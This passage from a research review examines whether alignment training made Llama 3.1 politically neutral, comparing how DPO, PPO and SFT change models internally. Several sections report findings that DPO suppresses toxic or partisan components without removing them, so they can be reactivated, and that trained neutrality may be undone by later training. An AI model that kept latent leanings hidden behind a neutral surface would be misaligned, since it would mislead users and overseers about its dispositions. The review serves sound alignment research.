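Tam credited RLHF with Llama 3.1's neutrality in the title of the first version of *The Neutral Mask*. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, without reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling is further SFT on the model's own answers that a reward model scores highest. Tam mostly writes "alignment training" instead in the current version, and warns that a model trained with DPO may behave differently from one trained with PPO.

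Tam compared the model from before all three methods with the model from after them, so we can't attribute the result to any one method. DPO was one of the three, so the experiment doesn't support a conclusion that someone might draw from the original title alone, that reinforcement learning hides political leanings and switching to DPO would avoid the problem.

Tulu 3 would allow a more precise test. It starts from the same Llama 3.1 base model and has public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Researchers could repeat Tam's measurements on each checkpoint, using a new probe each time but the same prompt format.

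### DPO can suppress a behavior without deleting it

Research on toxic language gives more direct evidence about DPO. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small model, on 24,576 pairs in which the chosen text was harmless and the rejected text was toxic. Training reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed its parameters. The components that promoted insults and swearing remained but were less active. When the researchers made just seven of them easier to activate, the score rose to 0.458.

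*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) showed that this explanation was incomplete. In four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the reduced activity of the toxic components accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. Most of the effect came from small shifts spread across the whole network. Roughly half of the neurons moved towards toxicity and half away from it, but together they reduced it.

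If DPO's changes to political answers are similarly distributed, inspecting five political features will miss most of them. The toxicity experiments also had the clear target of reducing one behavior. But neutrality on immigration requires a model to produce arguments for both sides, so training can't achieve it just by suppressing political content.

Training can change a model's behavior substantially without creating a new mechanism. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares methods for teaching models to answer from a supplied text. GRPO had a small effect, SFT a moderate one and DPO the largest, but the paper attributes the gains to machinery the models already had.

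### How DPO and PPO change a model internally

Researchers have begun to compare the internal effects of DPO and PPO, though not yet for political opinions. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small chat models on versions of UltraFeedback using six methods. PPO and SimPO largely preserved how the models represented the difference between chosen and rejected answers. DPO rotated many of the models' features, and in two of the three models this difference became harder for a linear probe to detect. The experiment does not show that these internal changes caused any change in behavior.

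*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on math problems, models trained with PPO or GRPO generally had stronger and more varied internal activity than before, while DPO's effects were weaker or inconsistent. This seems to be the opposite of the previous result, but both can be true because activity can grow stronger without changing how a model represents preferences. Zhang and colleagues also tested DPO on only one pair of models and the other algorithms on different pairs, so the difference between DPO and the others could come from the models.

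Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that PPO, GRPO and DPO each changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. Different algorithms changed many of the same parameters, with more overlap than chance would predict.

#### Differences between repeated runs

Some apparent effects of an algorithm may be random variation. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, repeated the same training with different random seeds on a small Qwen model. They measured how much the strongest connections between features differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. These are the results after 29 training steps:

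| Method | Distance from the base model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |

The SFT runs ended clearly further from the starting model than from each other. For DPO, the two distances were almost the same, so a comparison based on one DPO run can mistake noise for an effect. The training was very short and taught the model to call software functions, so this result doesn't show that DPO has little effect in full post-training. Llama 3.1's post-training was much more extensive, so the overall change Tam found is probably real, but a second run might not silence the same features.

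Repeated runs may be even more important for PPO than for DPO. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), DPO changed the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B in almost exactly the same direction across three seeds, with a similarity of at least 0.998 out of 1. For PPO, the similarity fell as low as 0.21 on some of the same measures.

### How durable is trained neutrality?

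If post-training leaves a model able to write partisan text, later training can make it do so again, though this won't necessarily happen by accident. The size of a parameter change doesn't by itself determine whether it lasts, because later training can leave a small change undisturbed or remove a large one by directly opposing it. In the experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues described earlier, a second round of SFT on balanced data returned even strongly partisan models to an equal split. SFT on one-sided data could presumably undo neutrality in the same way.

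The effect of further preference training is harder to predict. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes models trained with DPO on one set of preferences and then on another. In some cases the two preferences weakened each other, while in others the second round strengthened the first preference. The result depended on how the two goals were related and how strong the training signal was. Preferences changed even when the two rounds moved the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, so a developer can't assume that training on a different goal will leave political neutrality intact. It is safest to repeat the political tests after every later stage, including stages whose data contain no political content.

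Findings from models trained on one narrow subject may not apply to ordinary chatbots. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves strong traces of its subject in a model's internal states, even when the model processes unrelated text. Mixing ordinary data into the training mostly removed these traces. A model trained only on partisan answers might therefore represent its opinions differently from a chatbot that acquired a leaning through broad post-training.

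Tam argues that long conversations could also threaten neutrality, because a model could gradually infer a user's politics and even a small internal shift might then tip its answers towards one party. In the post-trained model, features that push the partisan score in opposite directions nearly cancel out, leaving a net contribution of only 0.041. But the answers stayed balanced even when steering with a single feature shifted the score by as much as 1.46, so a small change in the score is unlikely to tip the answers by itself.

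Tam didn't test long conversations. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT found that memory of past conversations moved answers only slightly towards the user's party, but it didn't track answers over one long political discussion. Researchers could test for drift directly by asking the model the same question at the start and end of many conversations, some that reveal the user's politics and others of equal length that don't. If the answers drifted only in the first group, the cause would be the user's politics rather than the conversation's length.
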